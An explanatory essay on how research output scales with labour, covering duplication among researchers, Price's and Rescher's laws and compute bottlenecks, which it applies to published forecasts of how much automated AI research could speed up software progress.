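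Yudkowsky proposed testing how strong a feedback is by giving researchers much better technology from outside, without the knowledge of how to make it, and seeing how much their progress speeds up. He guessed that if Intel's engineers in 2008 had received computers from 2018, the next doubling would have taken 17 months instead of 18. If the engineers had themselves been running on the chips, chips from six doublings ahead would have made progress 64 times as fast. Using computers in research is therefore a much weaker feedback than having the computers do the research.

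A former Intel engineer who joined the discussion thought the first guess was far too low. He expected chip design time to shrink roughly in proportion to the growth in computing power, because engineers relied so heavily on simulation. But he expected much less effect on the development of manufacturing processes, which required physical experiments. These were one person's impressions, but they suggest that one activity in an industry can meet the condition while another does not.

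### The first jump and the later acceleration

A sudden increase in labour immediately speeds up research, and the feedback loop then makes the pace rise further or fall. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers both effects in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It first argues that once AI can do all the work of AI researchers, companies could run vastly more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would be much faster than today. It then considers whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of computer chips stayed constant, as better software produced more research labour.

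The answer to the second question depends on r, and a forecaster can estimate r without knowing λ. When labour grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of technology settles at r times that rate, so

r = (growth rate of technology) / (growth rate of labour)

Forethought makes this comparison for AI and concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1. The method works only if growth has been steady and the forecaster measures technology in units that match the labour it will supply.

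The first jump is different because it depends directly on λ. The next table shows two models with r = 2 and two with r = 0.5. In each, labour suddenly rises a hundredfold and then grows in proportion to technology.

| λ | φ | r | Immediate change in pace | Length of each doubling relative to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 100 times faster | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 10 times faster | 0.84 |
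| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 100 times faster | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 10 times faster | 1.41 |

Both models with r = 2 predict an explosion, but on very different timescales. Suppose the next doubling would have taken 35 years with the old workforce. In the linear model, that doubling takes about four months after the jump, and the whole series of doublings ends after 14 months. In the model with λ = 0.5, it takes three and a half years, and the series ends after 22 years. For any given r, a higher λ makes the first jump larger and the acceleration or slowdown that follows sharper.

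Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, build a model with this structure. They imagine AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This raises effective labour 900-fold, so under the linear rule, progress in AI software would be 900 times as fast.

Their simple model of research gives a far smaller figure, about 15. They assume that labour and computing power for experiments each account for half of software progress, and that computing power stays constant. This gives thinking speed an exponent of 0.5, so thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace by 5.5. The number of researchers has an exponent of only 0.3, because they multiply the 0.5 by 0.6 to allow for duplication, so 30 times as many researchers multiply the pace by 2.8. Multiplying the two effects gives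 about 15. Without the allowance for duplication the result would be 30, so most of the gap between 15 and 900 comes from the fixed amount of computing power.

Davidson and Houlden also draw on surveys of AI researchers, which imply speed-ups of 10 to 28 times. They choose a lower median, 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because earlier and weaker AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements.

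To model growth after the jump, the forecasters replace λ in the feedback loop with p, the exponent on parallel labour when computing power is fixed. Their median for p is 0.3. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, which is the earlier formula written in terms of r. Their median for r is 1.2, and their range of 0.4 to 3.6 reflects how uncertain the evidence is. At the medians, each doubling takes about 97 per cent as long as the one before, so progress would take 20 doublings to become twice as fast.

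Software cannot improve without limit, so in their full model Davidson and Houlden make r fall by a fixed amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at an assumed ceiling. If every parameter takes its median value, r drops below 1 after about eight doublings. Progress is by then only about a sixth faster than just after the first jump, and it slows from there, so nearly all the speed-up comes from that jump. Much greater acceleration requires a higher r, a more distant ceiling, or both.

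Davidson and Houlden conclude that there is about a 60 per cent chance that software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that they would compress more than ten. They count software as half of recent AI progress, so a year at eight times the usual pace of software progress is worth four years of overall progress. The three-year forecast depends mainly on the size of the jump, although much of the argument about an "intelligence explosion" is about whether r exceeds 1. Davidson and Houlden describe the exercise as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

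They sample r and p independently, although both depend on the exponent on labour. They justify this by saying that the evidence is about r, so if the exponent on labour is higher, problems must also get harder more quickly.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, apply the idea of effective labour to technology in general. They define AI research effort as the number of human researchers, working remotely, needed to match AI's contribution. On the trends they describe, this number could grow 25-fold a year, because each year the computing power needed to run an AI system falls about tenfold and the computing power available grows 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. AI effort would therefore add little to the total at first, but soon after matching human effort it would make up nearly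 all research labour.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use an idea production function that is not linear in labour and allows both for duplication and for ideas getting harder to find. They calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to rise at least 600-fold over that decade. In their conservative scenario it rises five-fold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade, which they say would produce more than 300 years of progress. This scenario does not depend on a feedback loop, because labour grows as companies build more chips and people continue to improve the software. They give roughly even odds to a self-sustaining loop, which would add to that growth.

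In a simplified version of the calculation, suppose that effective labour has grown by 4 per cent a year and technology at a steady rate, and that labour now grows much faster for ten years. Progress in that decade, measured in years of progress at the old rate, depends on λ, the exponent on labour, but not on φ, because the historical trend determines φ once λ is given.

| Growth in labour over the decade | Years of progress if λ = 1 | Years of progress if λ = 0.5 |
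|---|---|---|
| 600-fold | 91 | 45 |
| 3,000-fold | 125 | 65 |
| 10 million-fold | 310 | 219 |

These round numbers do not reproduce MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure of 600, which depends on their own choice of parameters. But if labour really grows ten million-fold, the conclusion does not seem to need linearity. The decade would still contain a century of progress with λ as low as about 0.27. With 3,000-fold growth, about half as many doublings, the linear model still gives more than a century of progress, while the model with λ = 0.5 gives much less than a century.

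All of these figures assume that thinking is the only input. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the need for physical experiments, equipment and manual work would slow progress, so they raise the required increase in research effort tenfold, from about 1,000 to 10,000. They argue that AI could design better experiments, use more simulations, and advance quickly in fields such as mathematics that need little equipment. The tenfold allowance is a judgment, and if the missing inputs set a firm limit on progress, no amount of extra thinking would overcome it.

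A cognitive scientist objected to the paper's comparison between human and AI labour. The count of AI researchers rises when they get more computing power or better methods, but the count of human researchers does not rise when they get better computers and tools, which happens every year. He also doubted that the trends would continue, because they depend on each other. If software improved more slowly, companies would probably spend less on chips.

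The first objection affects the calculation as well as the comparison. If better tools have made human researchers more productive, then effective labour has been growing by more than 4 per cent a year, and past progress took more labour than the headcount suggests. Suppose the true figure was 8 per cent. In the linear model, a ten million-fold increase would then produce 164 years of progress instead of 310, and a 600-fold increase would produce 54 years instead of 91. The correction roughly halves the results, but the conservative scenario still produces more than a century of progress.

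The second objection is more serious, because the conclusion depends on labour growing by several orders of magnitude. One of the paper's authors replied that nobody could assume the trends would hold, but that it was reasonable to expect them to continue somewhat further because they had already lasted through very large increases in computing power. He also put the chance of a self-sustaining software loop at perhaps 40 per cent, and said the case for much faster technological progress did not depend on it.

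## Do more researchers working at once duplicate one another?

People who work at the same time may repeat one another's work, which economists call stepping on toes. Allowing for this halved the speed-up in Davidson and Houlden's simple model of AI research. The allowance is normally a power law, in which output is proportional to L^λ, where L is the amount of labour, and duplication is the usual reason for setting λ below 1. Ten times the labour gives 5 times the output if λ is 0.7, 3.2 times if it is 0.5 and 2 times if it is 0.3. A hundred times the labour gives 25, 10 and 4 times the output for the same values of λ.

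New recruits add less per person than the existing researchers produced before the field grew. If λ is 0.5 and a field grows from 100 researchers to 1,000, each of the 900 recruits adds, on average, about a quarter of what each of the original 100 produced before the growth. If λ is 0.3, each adds about a ninth.

A power law also assumes that doubling the workforce raises output by the same proportion at every size. Duplication alone does not imply this or any particular exponent, such as one half. To derive the shape of the curve, a model has to specify how researchers come to duplicate one another.

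### Choosing the same projects

Suppose a field has N equally valuable projects, and each of n researchers picks one at random without knowing what the others have picked. One researcher misses a given project with probability 1 − 1/N, so all n miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^n. The expected number of different projects that somebody works on is therefore

N[1 − (1 − 1/N)^n]

With 100 projects, ten researchers cover about 9.6 of them, a hundred cover about 63, and a thousand cover nearly all. The first tenfold increase in labour multiplies output by 6.6, and the next by only 1.6. No single exponent describes this curve. Measuring λ from small changes in staffing would give about 0.95 with ten researchers, 0.58 with a hundred and almost zero with a thousand.

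The loss from duplication depends on the number of researchers relative to the number of projects. With 10,000 projects, a thousand researchers would cover about 950, close to the linear rule. If new knowledge opens up projects as fast as the workforce grows, the ratio stays the same and output rises in proportion to labour. A field may therefore suffer little duplication if it expands slowly over decades, but a lot if it jumps to the same size in a year.

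Under the formula, a second person on a project adds nothing, which is right only if the first is sure to succeed. Suppose each attempt has a one in ten chance of success and attempts fail independently. A hundred researchers then solve about 9.5 of the 100 projects and a thousand solve about 63, so the tenfold increase multiplies output by 6.6 instead of 1.6. Several people trying the same hard problem are mostly not wasting their time, unless they all fail for the same reason.

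Real researchers do not choose projects at random, and this can reduce duplication or increase it. If a planner gave everyone a different project, 100 people would cover all 100 projects, and output would be proportional to labour until the list ran out. But if half of the 100 researchers crowded into the ten most fashionable projects and the other half chose at random among the remaining 90, they would cover only about 48 projects.

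There is some recent evidence of this kind of crowding. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (2024), a large study of scientific publications, concludes that scientists who use AI gain influence individually while science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics. According to Sciencenews.dk's *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*, these scientists concentrate in disciplines that already have large, structured datasets. James Evans, one of the study's researchers, says in the article that the practice is fine for some people, but that if everybody did it, they would compete over ever smaller gains in performance. A narrower focus does not by itself prove duplication, since a crowded topic may contain many different projects.

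### When only the best attempt counts

Researchers can also waste effort without repeating one another's work. If ten teams design ten different engines for the same aircraft, the manufacturer will build only one, and the other nine designs add little. Output then depends on how much the best of n attempts improves as n grows.

Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022) gives a general answer. Apart from random variation, the best of n independent attempts reaches the level that any single attempt has a 1/n chance of exceeding.

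If large successes are exponentially rare, the chance that an attempt is better than z is e^(−θz), where a higher θ means that good results are rarer. Setting this equal to 1/n gives

z = (ln n)/θ

so the best result grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts. On average, the best of 10 attempts is 2.9 times as good as an ordinary one, the best of 100 is 5.2 times as good, and the best of 1,000 is 7.5 times as good. Each tenfold increase in labour adds the same amount, so its proportional effect keeps shrinking.

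Success may instead follow a power law, also called a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding z is z^(−β). Setting this equal to 1/n gives

z = n^(1/β)

Output is a power law in labour with exponent λ = 1/β. If results that are twice as good are four times as rare, β is 2 and output rises with the square root of labour. If they are ten times as rare, doubling the best result takes ten times as many attempts, so λ is about 0.3.

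The two cases can be hard to tell apart in practice. Gilman (1991), in *Research Management Today*, described a "rule of tens" from his years running a materials laboratory at Allied Chemical. Over a decade, about 75 researchers had some 10,000 casual ideas, which led to about 1,000 written invention memos and 100 patent applications. About ten of the inventions were commercially significant, and one changed an industry. These counts show how rare each level of success was, but not how much more it was worth than the level before. If each level was worth ten times as much as the one before, the value of the best result would rise in proportion to the number of ideas. If each was worth twice as much, λ would be 0.3, and if each added the same amount, output would grow logarithmically.

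The next table compares these rules for a field that starts with 100 researchers.

| Rule | Output with 1,000 researchers, relative to 100 | Output with 10,000 researchers, relative to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 100 |
| Square root (λ = 0.5) | 3.2 | 10 |
| Power law with λ = 0.3 | 2 | 4 |
| Best attempt counts, large successes exponentially rare | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Random choice among 100 projects | 1.6 | 1.6 |
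| Random choice among 10,000 projects | 9.6 | 64 |

The best-known use of this mathematics in economics is Kortum (1997), *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*. Kortum wanted to explain why American industry had employed more and more scientists and engineers while the number of patents stayed roughly constant and productivity continued to rise. In his model, each researcher draws new production techniques from a fixed distribution, and producers use the best technique anyone has found. As that technique improves, fewer draws beat it, so each patent takes more research. For a constant number of patents to raise productivity by a constant percentage, the average patent must be a constant percentage improvement, and Kortum shows that this happens only if the distribution of techniques is Pareto.

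Kortum's n counts every draw ever made, not the people at work this year, so his result does not imply a λ of 1/β. The working-paper version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), assumes that each researcher has ideas at a constant rate and that ideas never arrive simultaneously. Twice as many researchers therefore make twice as many draws in a year, and at any given moment output is proportional to labour. All the diminishing returns come from the standard that past successes have set. In the idea production function, λ is 1 and φ is 1 − β.

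Suppose β is 2 and 100 researchers have each made one draw a year for 25 years, for a total of 2,500 draws. Another year with 100 researchers raises the best technique by about 2 per cent, while a year with 1,000 researchers raises it by about 18 per cent, or nine times as much. The exponent 1/β applies to labour only if the attempts all start together from the same point and the field can keep just one of them. Ten times the labour would then give only 3.2 times the progress.

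Economists also disagree about which distribution ideas come from. Jones is uncomfortable with having to assume a Pareto distribution. He shows that a thinner-tailed one, such as the exponential, can also produce steady growth if ideas are combinations of existing ingredients, because the number of possible combinations rises so quickly. His version implies that the number of valuable new ideas rises every year, while Kortum's implies that it stays constant. Jones supports his version with the growing numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers. Kortum left out patents from foreign inventors and cited Griliches (1990), who found that domestic patent applications in the United States had shown little trend since the 1920s.

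### Thinner talent and the cost of working together

A growing field may also run out of good people. If the ablest researchers join first, each new recruit is less productive than the last. Suppose the second-best researcher produces 1/√2 as much as the best, the third-best 1/√3 as much, and so on. Total output then grows roughly with the square root of the number of researchers, even though nobody repeats anyone else's work. If the second-best instead produces 1/2 as much as the best, the third-best 1/3 as much, and so on, total output grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of researchers.

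Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex describes an extreme form of this argument, which he heard at a conference. It holds that five inspired geniuses and five competent careerists make as much progress as the same five geniuses and 500,000 careerists. People support it with figures on scientists' output. Nintil's *Newton hypothesis* quotes a count by Ioannidis and colleagues of about 15 million scientists who published something between 1996 and 2011. Only 1 per cent published every year, but they accounted for 40 per cent of all papers and 87 per cent of those with more than 1,000 citations.

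These figures do not measure what the other 99 per cent contributed. Many of the most prolific scientists run laboratories, and their names appear on work that depended on students and assistants. Gilman says that a chemist credited with 340 papers in ten years "must have had many helpers". The argument also depends on the assumption that the best people have already joined, which is more plausible for an old and prestigious field than for a new one that most talented students have never heard of.

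Hiring more researchers can mean hiring less able ones, which lowers the returns to headcount but not necessarily to effective labour. This would not happen with copies of a single AI system, which would all be equally able. But the copies might duplicate one another's work more than people do, because they would tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes.

A larger workforce also needs more coordination. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 1,000 people form almost 500,000. If everyone spent 0.1% of their time coordinating with each colleague, 100 people would do the work of 90, and 500 would do the work of 250. After that, each new recruit would reduce total output. Researchers avoid this in practice by dividing into groups that mostly ignore one another, but then one group may not know that another has already solved its problem.

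Kenna and Berche modelled this process for academic groups in *Managing research quality*. In their model, a group's quality rises linearly with its size up to an "upper critical mass", then levels off because large groups tend to fragment. Quality is an average across the group's members, so total output rises more than proportionally with size below the critical mass and still rises above it, roughly in proportion.

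### Price's square root and Rescher's logarithm

Two older claims about the productivity of science were not originally about what happens when more people work at once, though both seem to provide formulas for diminishing returns.

The square root comes from the historian of science Derek de Solla Price and his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science*. Under Price's law, half of the papers in a field come from a number of authors equal to the square root of the field's total number of authors. Wikipedia's *Price's law* gives the example of a field in which 25 authors write 100 papers, where five authors should account for 50 of them. The law describes how unevenly authors share the output and does not predict how much a larger field produces.

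Price's law is consistent with output rising either in proportion to the number of authors or only with its square root. Suppose a field has 100 authors and 1,000 papers, of which the ten leading authors write 500, or 50 each. If the field grows to 10,000 authors, Price's law implies that 100 of them will write half the papers. If those 100 still write 50 each, the field produces 10,000 papers, and output has risen with the square root of the workforce. If they write 500 each, the field produces 100,000 papers, and output has risen in proportion to the workforce.

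Price's evidence was about individual careers. He used counts by Alfred Lotka, who had found that the number of authors with n papers falls off roughly as 1/n². Gilman reproduces Lotka's figures for 6,900 chemists, of whom 3,400 had published one paper in the period and about 50 had published ten. In *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, Price later derived distributions of this kind from the assumption that success makes further success more likely. If a field doubled in size and the distribution stayed the same, it would have twice as many authors at each level of output and twice as many papers.

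The logarithm comes from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" in *Scientific Progress* (1978). According to Owen Cotton-Barratt, who later arrived at a similar law independently, Rescher observed that first-rate discoveries had accumulated at a steady rate while the resources devoted to science grew exponentially. The logarithm of an exponential grows linearly, so Rescher concluded that the number of discoveries rises with the logarithm of resources.

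A logarithmic relation between total discoveries and total research effort differs from one between a year's discoveries and that year's workforce. If total discoveries equal c ln R, where c is a constant and R is the total research effort to date, then the rate of discovery is cL/R, where L is current labour. At any given moment, the rate is therefore proportional to labour. If effort has long grown by 4 per cent a year, R is about 25 years' worth of work at the current level. Ten times the labour for one year would then yield 8.6 times as many discoveries that year, and a hundred times the labour would yield 41 times as many. These figures are far closer to a linear rule than to one in which a year's discoveries depend on the logarithm of that year's workforce.

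Rescher's trend does not show that λ is 1 either, because the trend would look the same if λ were 0.5 and discoveries were getting harder more slowly.

Cotton-Barratt derives the logarithm from how problems vary in difficulty. Suppose a field has ten problems that take about one researcher-year each, ten that take 10, ten that take 100, and so on. Researchers who start with the easiest solve the first ten after 10 researcher-years, the next ten after 110 and the next ten after 1,110. Each set of ten takes about ten times as much work as the last. The easy problems run out in the same way whether researchers work at the same time or one after another, so this argument is also about problems getting harder, not about duplication.

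Cotton-Barratt cites drug research in the United States as an example, where the total number of approved drugs has risen roughly in a straight line while resources have grown exponentially. He adds that a lack of easy targets may not fully explain this. He also expects returns to be higher than the logarithmic law implies at the start of a field's life and lower near the end.

*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) tested the law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. It measured returns by the number of first-rate contributors and investment by the number of people at work. The logarithm fitted well except in each discipline's early phases, when a square root fitted better, but the relationship fluctuated strongly over time.

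He measured output by counting people rather than discoveries, and a historical record of the best scientists may have room for only so many names. When he counted new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics instead, he found constant or increasing returns. So output in the same century of mathematics can appear to grow logarithmically, linearly or faster than linearly with labour, depending on what is counted.

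### Laboratories, universities and companies

Surveys of present-day research groups avoid some problems of long historical series, because all the groups work with roughly the same stock of knowledge. For *Research groups*, the biologist Isabelle Cook and two colleagues collected data from 398 laboratory heads in British university biology departments. The average group had 7.3 members, including its head, and had published 22 papers in five years. The three fitted a power law relating papers to group size and got an exponent of 0.57, so groups twice as large published only about 1.5 times as many papers.

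*Research groups* found that a straight line fitted the same data well when the head of the group was counted separately from the other members. A group published about 10.1 papers plus 1.9 for each additional member, with no significant sign that the tenth member added less than the second. The exponent is below 1 because each group has only one head, who seems to contribute much more than anyone else, and that contribution makes up a smaller share of the total as the group grows. The paper's preprint described this finding as a linear increase, and the published version described it as diminishing returns.

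The difference matters when a field expands. On the fitted line, a group of five publishes about 18 papers in five years and a group of ten about 27, but two groups of five would publish about 35. A country could double its papers by doubling its number of laboratories, if the new heads were as good as the existing ones, but it would get diminishing returns if it put all its new staff into existing laboratories.

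The survey has several weaknesses. Cook and her colleagues wrote to 2,849 academics, and those who replied may not have been typical. Group size explained less than a fifth of the variation in the number of papers, and productive scientists may attract more staff, rather than more staff making them productive. The papers had an average of 9.3 authors, so one paper could count towards several groups, but counting only papers on which the head of the group was first or last author barely changed the exponent.

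Results for larger organisations vary even more. *Returns to scale in research*, a preliminary review by AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, lists eight studies of universities and countries. Economics research in British universities showed constant returns, as did most Australian and English universities in studies that also counted teaching. American universities showed decreasing returns on average, and the results for Dutch universities depended on their specialisation. Both studies of whole countries found mostly increasing returns. In one, which covered economics research, the United States was the only exception.

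AI Impacts suggests that small organisations may gain from growth until they reach an efficient size and lose from it afterwards. This could explain the American exception, but the evidence is weak. Most of the studies compare each organisation with the best performers in the same sample, a method that is sensitive to measurement errors and always rates at least one organisation as fully efficient. They also measure the effect of increasing every input together. A university that doubles its output by doubling its staff, equipment and buildings has constant returns to scale, but its λ could still be well below 1, because doubling the staff alone might increase output by much less.

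Gilman cites one study that does find a square-root relationship. Among 145 companies that each received at least one American patent a month from 1976 to 1980, the number of patents rose with the square root of the research budget, so a company with four times the budget of another obtained about twice as many patents. But the minimum of one patent a month probably made patents appear to rise more slowly with budget than they really do, because companies with small budgets could enter the sample only if they had unusually many patents for their size. Gilman also attributes part of the variation to differences in what companies wanted from their research.

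These comparisons cannot settle how a whole field responds to more labour, because crowding across the field affects every organisation in it and paper counts include repeated findings. The British laboratories also show how returns can diminish within groups even when the field's output would grow in proportion to the number of groups.

### Slow, normal and automated companies

No field has received a fifty-fold increase in labour overnight, so forecasters have looked for other ways to judge its effect. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) ask readers to start with a company that has lost labour instead of gaining it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, did most of the writing, and the estimates are his. He imagines three companies that each use the same total computing power, equal to 10 million Nvidia H100 chips running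 for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to leading AI companies after rapid hiring | Among the world's 100 best |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, and so do 50 years of thinking in one year. Greenblatt guesses that SlowCorp would achieve at most about a tenth as much in its week as NormalCorp would in its year. He argues that if losing that much labour is so damaging, gaining a similar amount should help a great deal. He concludes that AutomatedCorp should progress at least roughly ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times.

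NormalCorp has five times as many people as SlowCorp, but AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many as NormalCorp. Greenblatt chose these numbers to allow for duplication that gets worse as a workforce grows. They are roughly equivalent to an exponent of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, so the five-fold increase multiplies output by 3.1 and the fifty-fold increase by 3.2. With an exponent of 0.7 throughout, the fifty-fold increase would have multiplied output by 15.

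Random choice among projects gives a reason for such a switch, but it implies an even sharper one. Suppose that everyone chooses at random from a fixed list of equally valuable projects, and that duplication limits the growth in output from 800 to 4,000 people as much as an exponent of 0.7 implies. The list must then contain about 2,900 projects, and 4,000 people cover three-quarters of it. Going to 200,000 people would raise output by only a third. An exponent of 0.3 over that range therefore implies that the list grows, or that the AI researchers coordinate much better than chance.

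One commenter on the post worried that a thousand AI research groups working in parallel might arrive at "the same 20 insights 50 times", and thought a tenfold speed-up was more likely than a twenty-fold one. Greenblatt replied that parallel labour was the less important part of the change. He calculated that, with an exponent of 0.4, 50 times as many workers would increase speed only five-fold, and added that the AI researchers also think 50 times as fast. He described 0.4 as about the harshest penalty he had heard of, although his own comparison uses 0.3 for the larger step. He also assumes that the AI researchers think differently enough from one another to find the best ideas, which sets aside one of the main reasons to expect copies to duplicate one another's work.

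His argument depends on the two steps being similar in their other effects, and he lists several ways they may differ. Researchers with only a week would spend much of it getting started, so SlowCorp may suffer more than the loss of time alone would suggest. The changes in quality may also have unequal effects, because SlowCorp loses all its best researchers while AutomatedCorp mostly improves its average ones, and a company that already has some outstanding people may gain less from having more of them. A company may also have chosen its staff and computing power to suit each other, in which case a large change in either direction would upset the balance. This raises the question of whether fixed computing power limits what extra labour can do.

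Greenblatt answers these doubts with another thought experiment, about aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people and whose best researchers are only as good as our median ones. To them, a normal human company would look much like AutomatedCorp. They might also suspect that increasing labour beyond their own level would not help, and they would be wrong. Greenblatt concludes that people should not assume returns fall off just above the human level without specific evidence about how AI research works. This is a fair demand, but duplication depends on how many researchers there are for each useful project, and a company could learn something about that by observing how often its teams repeat one another's work.

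Another commenter raised a more damaging objection. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher, but nobody has developed methods for working with so many, because existing methods suit companies with far more people per chip. If labour had always been this scarce, SlowCorp would have automated more of its experiments long ago and would cope much better than a company that suddenly lost its staff. Some of its tenfold disadvantage therefore comes from the sudden change rather than the lack of labour. A sudden change would hold AutomatedCorp back too, so the estimate of its gain should be smaller. The commenter tried to imagine a SlowCorp that had adapted to scarce labour, but had no idea how fast it would progress.

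## What happens when equipment, experiments or sequence limit the work?

Researchers need microscopes, computers and time for experiments to run. If a field gains ten times as many people but no more equipment, its output may rise much less than tenfold, even if nobody repeats anyone else's work. How far it falls short depends on how well extra thinking can make up for the lack of equipment or time.

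### More labour with the same equipment

The simplest way to include equipment is the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists have long used for ordinary production. It combines labour L and equipment K into a single quantity of research effort, F:

F = K^γ L^(1−γ)

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much equipment matters. If γ is 0.5 and equipment stays the same, ten times the labour multiplies effort by 3.2 and a hundred times the labour multiplies it by 10. A tenfold increase in labour always multiplies effort by the same factor, however scarce equipment becomes.

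If effort F replaces L in the idea production function, research output is proportional to F^λ, where λ allows for duplication. The overall exponent on labour is then λ(1−γ), which is how Davidson and Houlden got their exponent of 0.3 for parallel AI labour.

An exponent of 0.5 on labour could mean that researchers duplicate one another's work or that they are short of equipment. Data on labour and output alone cannot separate these two effects. The difference would appear if equipment rose along with labour, because that would remove the shortage but not the duplication.

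The CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution", is more general and allows for a ceiling:

F = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The substitution parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and as ρ approaches 0 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Below 0 they are complements, so a shortage of either one limits how much the other can add to output. Many economists instead report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which is below 1 when ρ is below 0.

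Suppose ρ is −0.2, the two inputs have equal weights, and equipment stays at 1. The formula becomes

F = (0.5 + 0.5 L^(−0.2))^(−5)

With ten times the labour, L^(−0.2) is 0.63, the bracket is 0.82, and effort is 2.8 times its starting level. With a hundred times the labour, the bracket is 0.70 and effort is 6 times its starting level. As labour grows without limit, the labour term approaches zero and the bracket approaches 0.5, so effort approaches 32 times its starting level.

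The next table repeats the calculation for other values of ρ.

| ρ | σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite | 5.5 | 50.5 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |

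Even in the top row, ten times the labour does not give ten times the effort, because half of the original effort came from equipment. Effort there rises linearly with labour but is not proportional to it.

When ρ is below 0, the exponent on labour also falls as labour grows. At ρ = −0.2, it starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.39 with ten times the labour and 0.28 with a hundred times. A forecaster who measured 0.5 from small changes in staffing and assumed it stayed constant would predict a tenfold gain in output from a hundredfold increase in labour, but the true gain would be sixfold.

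The ceiling equals γ^(1/ρ), so it also depends heavily on γ, the weight given to equipment. With ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is about 6 if γ is 0.7 and about 400 if γ is 0.3. An estimate of ρ alone is therefore not enough to determine the ceiling.

### The dispute over computing power

For AI research, the scarce equipment is computing power, or "compute". Better software might let a company run ever more AI researchers on the same chips, but those researchers would still need chips for their experiments. If labour and compute are complements, adding researchers with the same compute can raise the pace of research only up to a ceiling. Research would then slow down as ideas get harder to find.

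Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when growth keeps accelerating in these conditions. They assume that AI can fully replace human researchers, that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to software quality, and that the number of chips stays constant. The answer depends on σ:

| Substitution between compute and labour | Condition for growth to keep accelerating |
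|---|---|
| Easy (σ above 1) | φ + λ > 1 |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 |
| Difficult (σ below 1) | φ > 1 |

The top row gives the condition for a feedback loop in which labour is the only input. The bottom row has no λ because research effort has a ceiling, however productive extra labour is at first. Growth can then accelerate for ever only if existing knowledge makes new ideas easier and easier to find. But in that case a fixed number of human researchers would also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

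These conditions concern whether acceleration can continue indefinitely. A temporary acceleration could still be very large, so much of the argument is about how far it could go before it stops. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, cited an estimate by Oberfield and Raval that σ is about 0.7 in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, Epoch argued, the feedback would fade before software became ten times as efficient.

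Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, reconstructs the calculation behind this argument. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, so with equal weights, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could speed up software progress to only about six times its current pace. The other economic estimates Davidson had heard of imply a ceiling of between about 2 and 100 times the current pace.

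Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while the forecast concerns labour rising by several orders of magnitude. Most also measure what happens soon after a change. If a factory suddenly doubled its workforce, the workers would get in one another's way at first, but managers could reorganise production over time. Davidson cites Charles Jones's hypothesis that, for this reason, ρ is below 0 in the short run and 0 in the long run. He adds that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise their work within days. That seems right if reorganising takes only thought, but finding new ways to do research might take many experiments.

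Another difference is that the manufacturing estimates concern the number of workers, not how clever or fast they are. Davidson mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. Their median answer was six times. If differences among current employees matter that much, it would be surprising if minds far better than any of them could add only another factor of six. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and companies already employ some top researchers, so today's pace includes part of that gain.

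Davidson also estimates ρ from the maximum speed-up that abundant labour could produce. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with such labour, such as designing smaller experiments, stopping bad ones early and optimising every part of the software, he finds a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. This implies that ρ is above about −0.2. The estimate is only as reliable as his intuition about the maximum, and he grants that a sceptic could accept a low one.

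He also questions whether research has to depend on its scarcest input. There may be several ways to improve AI, including better training data and software for organising the work of existing models, and a company could choose whichever needed the least compute. The objection succeeds only if every route needs a lot of compute.

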